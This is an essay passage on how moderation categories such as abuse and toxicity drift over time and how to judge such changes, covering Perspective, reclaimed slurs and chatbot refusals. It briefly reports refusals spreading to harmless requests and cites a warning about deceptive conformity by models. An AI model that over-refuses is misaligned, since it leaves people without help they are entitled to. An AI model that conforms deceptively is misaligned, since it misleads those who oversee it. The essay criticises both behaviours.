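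Keeping a category narrow also has drawbacks. Lady Hale observed in Yemshaw that it can be dangerous to ignore apparently trivial physical violence at home, because assaults often escalate. People who suffer milder mistreatment may also get no help if the only category is for the worst cases. Tiers of severity can reduce both problems if the penalties differ between tiers. The dilution argument is therefore strongest when a category leads to a single, severe response, as when a chatbot can only answer or refuse.

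### Five questions about a changed boundary

These accounts disagree about what matters most, but together they suggest five questions to ask about any change:

- Is there a reason for it that would hold whatever the base rate or the wording?
- Does the system treat like cases alike?
- Does the category still do its job?
- Could the people affected contest the change, including those it accuses?
- Did someone with the authority to make the change decide on it?

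A change in the base rate is a good reason to reconsider whether an ambiguous message such as "I will find you" is a threat, but not to reconsider "Okay, grandpa" when everyone knows what the sender meant. A change in wording should alter the verdict only if it changes the remark's meaning or its effect on the target.

Treating like cases alike makes it harder to invent a reason to suit a single case. If the forum counts jibes about being old as abuse, it should either count "Okay, kid" as abuse too or explain the difference. The explanation might be that older users face more hostility on the forum, which others can check.

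People accused of abuse have a particular interest in the right to contest a change. Likely victims will mainly report missed abuse, while people whose messages were removed will mainly report false alarms, so a procedure that consults only one group will give a partial picture of the errors. Galtung's concept of structural violence complicates this, because there may be no particular person to accuse. He avoided the word "exploitation" partly because it leads to unfounded accusations that somebody intended the harm.

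Ekins would reject a change made without authority, however good the reasons for it. A follower of Dworkin would reply that a legislature or company that authorises a rule also authorises the principle behind it, so working out what the principle requires is part of obeying the rule. Both positions have some force, but a secret improvement by a model's provider is hard to defend on either, because the forum that uses the model did not authorise the change and nobody has offered it an argument about what its own principle requires.

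### Applying the questions to four kinds of drift

| Change | A reason that holds generally | Like cases treated alike | Category does its job | Open to challenge | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters widen "abuse" because clear cases are rare | No | No, labels depend on when a message arrived | Worse, if penalties stay the same | Rarely, because few notice it | No |
| Refusals spread to harmless requests | No | No | No | Hardly | The training was, the spread was not |
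| Perspective stops treating "gay" as toxic | Yes | More than before | Better | Yes, with public examples | Yes, by Jigsaw |
| A forum permits reclaimed slurs | Yes | Only if the system can tell who is speaking | Partly | Yes, if the forum consults the group | Yes, if the forum decides |

The one serious defence of widening a category as clear cases become rare is that threats may once have taken up so much attention that people noticed milder mistreatment only after threats declined. If so, we would expect raters to keep the wider boundary when threats return. Levari and colleagues found the opposite with coloured dots, where the category narrowed once clear cases became more common. A forum with fewer threats might still have good reason to act on milder insults, because its moderators have more time. It can announce this as a change in enforcement without claiming that the insults have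 become worse.

Spreading refusals are most clearly wrong when they treat similar cases differently. A chatbot that answers a question about opening a door with a key but refuses one about opening a filing cabinet is reacting to a word that makes no moral difference. The same process can also produce correct refusals, as when López-Ávila and colleagues' model began to refuse other kinds of harmful request. But the model refused safe requests for the same reason, so the improvement was partly luck.

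The identity-term correction shows that narrowing a category can be moral learning, since saying that one is gay is not rude. Perspective later narrowed its toxicity category without explanation, and that change is harder to judge. Fewer texts counted as toxic in both cases, so we can't tell from the direction of a change whether it was an improvement.

There is a good reason to treat reclaimed slurs differently, since using one as a friendly greeting within a group does not express contempt for that group. Edelman and colleagues expect failures such as moderation systems banning minorities for reclaiming slurs when developers write values as plain text without further structure. But a system may be unable to apply a well-justified exception. When Chance and Chang exempted reclaimed slurs, the policy improved, but ShieldGemma mostly just became more permissive. Members of a group may also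 disagree about whether a slur is acceptable, so consulting them does not guarantee a single answer.

### When narrowing removes a victim

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. The main argument was that homosexuality in itself does not regularly cause distress or impairment, and people could test this argument against other conditions on the list. Gay activists had publicly challenged the classification, and the association's members upheld the decision in a vote the following year. This narrowing of the category "mental disorder" does well on all five questions.

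Other changes narrow a category and remove protection without showing that the conduct is harmless. Cawston discusses definitions of violence as the violation of a person's rights. Under such a definition, people can stop counting an act as violence, without treating the victim any differently, by denying that the victim has the right, for example because the victim is an animal, a child or a non-citizen. If a forum decided that insults to some group were no longer abusive, it would need to explain why the same insults to other groups still were. Meta owes its users such an explanation for allowing claims of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, unless its policy also allows such claims based on religion or race.

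### Judging with concepts that have also moved

People judge a new boundary with their present concepts, which may have drifted too. Today's raters will probably find the reasons for today's standard convincing, just as earlier raters did with theirs. The five questions don't solve this problem, because raters must still decide which cases are alike and what counts as a good reason.

Edelman and colleagues draw on philosophical work that compares standards without assuming a neutral judge. One value can improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it that people could recognise. When honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should take priority. For a classifier, supporters of a new boundary should be able to argue from something that supporters of the old one already accepted, as Lord Rodger did when he argued from a shared concern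 about harm. If the only argument is that people now see things differently, the boundary might equally have moved in the opposite direction.

A forum could make such comparisons easier by storing the raters' reasons with its anchor messages. Later raters could then see whether they had answered an earlier argument or forgotten it. But comparing the two groups would not reveal a blind spot they both shared.

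Asking for reasons creates another difficulty, because real moral progress also had causes other than reasons. Economic interests, wars and changes in fashion have affected which practices people condemned. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that make them unreliable. If every value with a non-rational cause were suspect, the rejection of slavery might be as doubtful as a rater's judgment that shifted because threats became rare.

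The usual reply separates what caused a belief from what justifies it. Someone may first have opposed slavery because it competed with his own business, and later come to understand why it was wrong. Edelman and colleagues argue that the rejection of slavery was not an arbitrary change of preference, because more general principles of human dignity support it. This reply is sound but incomplete, because people are also good at finding justifications for what they already believe. A reason deserves more confidence if it has consequences that its supporters did not want. For example, people who accept a principle that condemns their own insults as well as their opponents' probably did not choose it just to win the argument.

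The cause of a change can't prove that the new boundary is wrong. Raters who began to flag mild insults because threats were rare may have ended up with a better standard. But the shift itself is no reason to think so, and the forum would need an independent argument before adopting the new standard.

### Can a model learn morally, or only track usage?

A classifier trained to predict raters' labels learns to match their judgments, whether those come from a good argument or from fashion. The labels record the raters' judgments but not their reasons, so the training gives the model no way to tell the two apart.

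*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes systems that behave in line with human values from artificial moral agents, which would share those values. It adds that even a real moral agent might not have the same values as people. Close agreement with raters is therefore poor evidence of moral understanding. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of how well language models handle social norms, also warns in its ethics statement that models able to adopt unstated conventions could make deceptive conformity easier.

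Learning from usage does not rule out moral learning in a person, and it is not obvious why it should in a machine. Children learn words such as "cruel" largely by hearing how others use them, and some later criticise the people who taught them. Language models have learned from arguments as well as labels, and they can state a principle, apply it to new cases and point out that a policy is inconsistent. *The Specification Trap* (2025) leaves open whether moral agency requires consciousness or only the right functional organisation.

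A forum could test some of this disagreement by giving a model an argument that insults about age demean people, without any new labels, and seeing which verdicts change. If the model learns from the argument, it should reconsider "Okay, kid" but keep its verdict on a message that thanks someone's grandpa. A fluent but bad argument for the opposite conclusion should not change its verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, retelling the same conflict often changed a model's verdict, which suggests that those models would not pass this test reliably. People's moral judgments are also sensitive to presentation, so models should be compared with careful human raters rather than held to perfect consistency.

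Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values together with their justifications, so that a system could distinguish an improvement from a change caused by pressure or fashion. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. In the meantime, a forum can use a model's arguments without settling whether the model understands them. The model can generate a proposal to count jibes about age as abuse, with supporting reasons, and the managers can decide whether to adopt it.

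### Freezing the standard or updating it

With a frozen standard, users know the rules, researchers can compare one year with another, and nobody can move the boundary by manipulating raters or flooding the forum with examples. Freezing also prevents the forum from punishing people under a rule that did not exist when they posted.

Freezing a category also preserves old mistakes. A frozen first version of Perspective would still rate "I am a gay man" as toxic, and the council would still have turned Yemshaw away under the 2006 ruling. *The Specification Trap* argues that a fixed specification of values creates weaknesses that become more serious as AI systems become more capable. But it says it can't yet explain how to distinguish healthy development from drift or manipulation. Without that explanation, its argument is a stronger reason to make revision possible than to let a model revise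 itself.

A forum could hold its standard fixed between scheduled reviews. At each review it would publish the proposed change and the reason for it, run the old and new versions on the same anchors, hear objections, and apply the new rule only to later messages. This would delay changes to the standard. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. For example, ten years passed between Yemshaw and the Domestic Abuse Act.

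A simple calculation shows when the delay is worth accepting. Let q be the share of proposed changes that are improvements, R the number of months a good change waits for review, and W the number of months a bad change lasts, if the system adopts it automatically, before someone reverses it. If every month of error does equal harm and reviews always reach the right answer, automatic updating does less harm when

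(1 − q) × W < q × R, which means q > W / (R + W).

If the alternative to automatic updating is a six-month wait, and bad changes also last six months, automatic updating is better when more than half of the changes are improvements. That threshold rises to three quarters if bad changes last 18 months, and falls to one quarter if users spot them within two months.

A category widened by mistake probably stays wrong for longer than one narrowed by mistake, because readers never see the messages it removes. This is a reason to review proposals to widen a category more strictly than proposals to narrow it. But the two errors may also do different amounts of harm each month, since a threat that stays up can be much worse than a joke that is removed. A forum could therefore widen its rule on threats immediately and review the change later, but delay widening its rule on insults.
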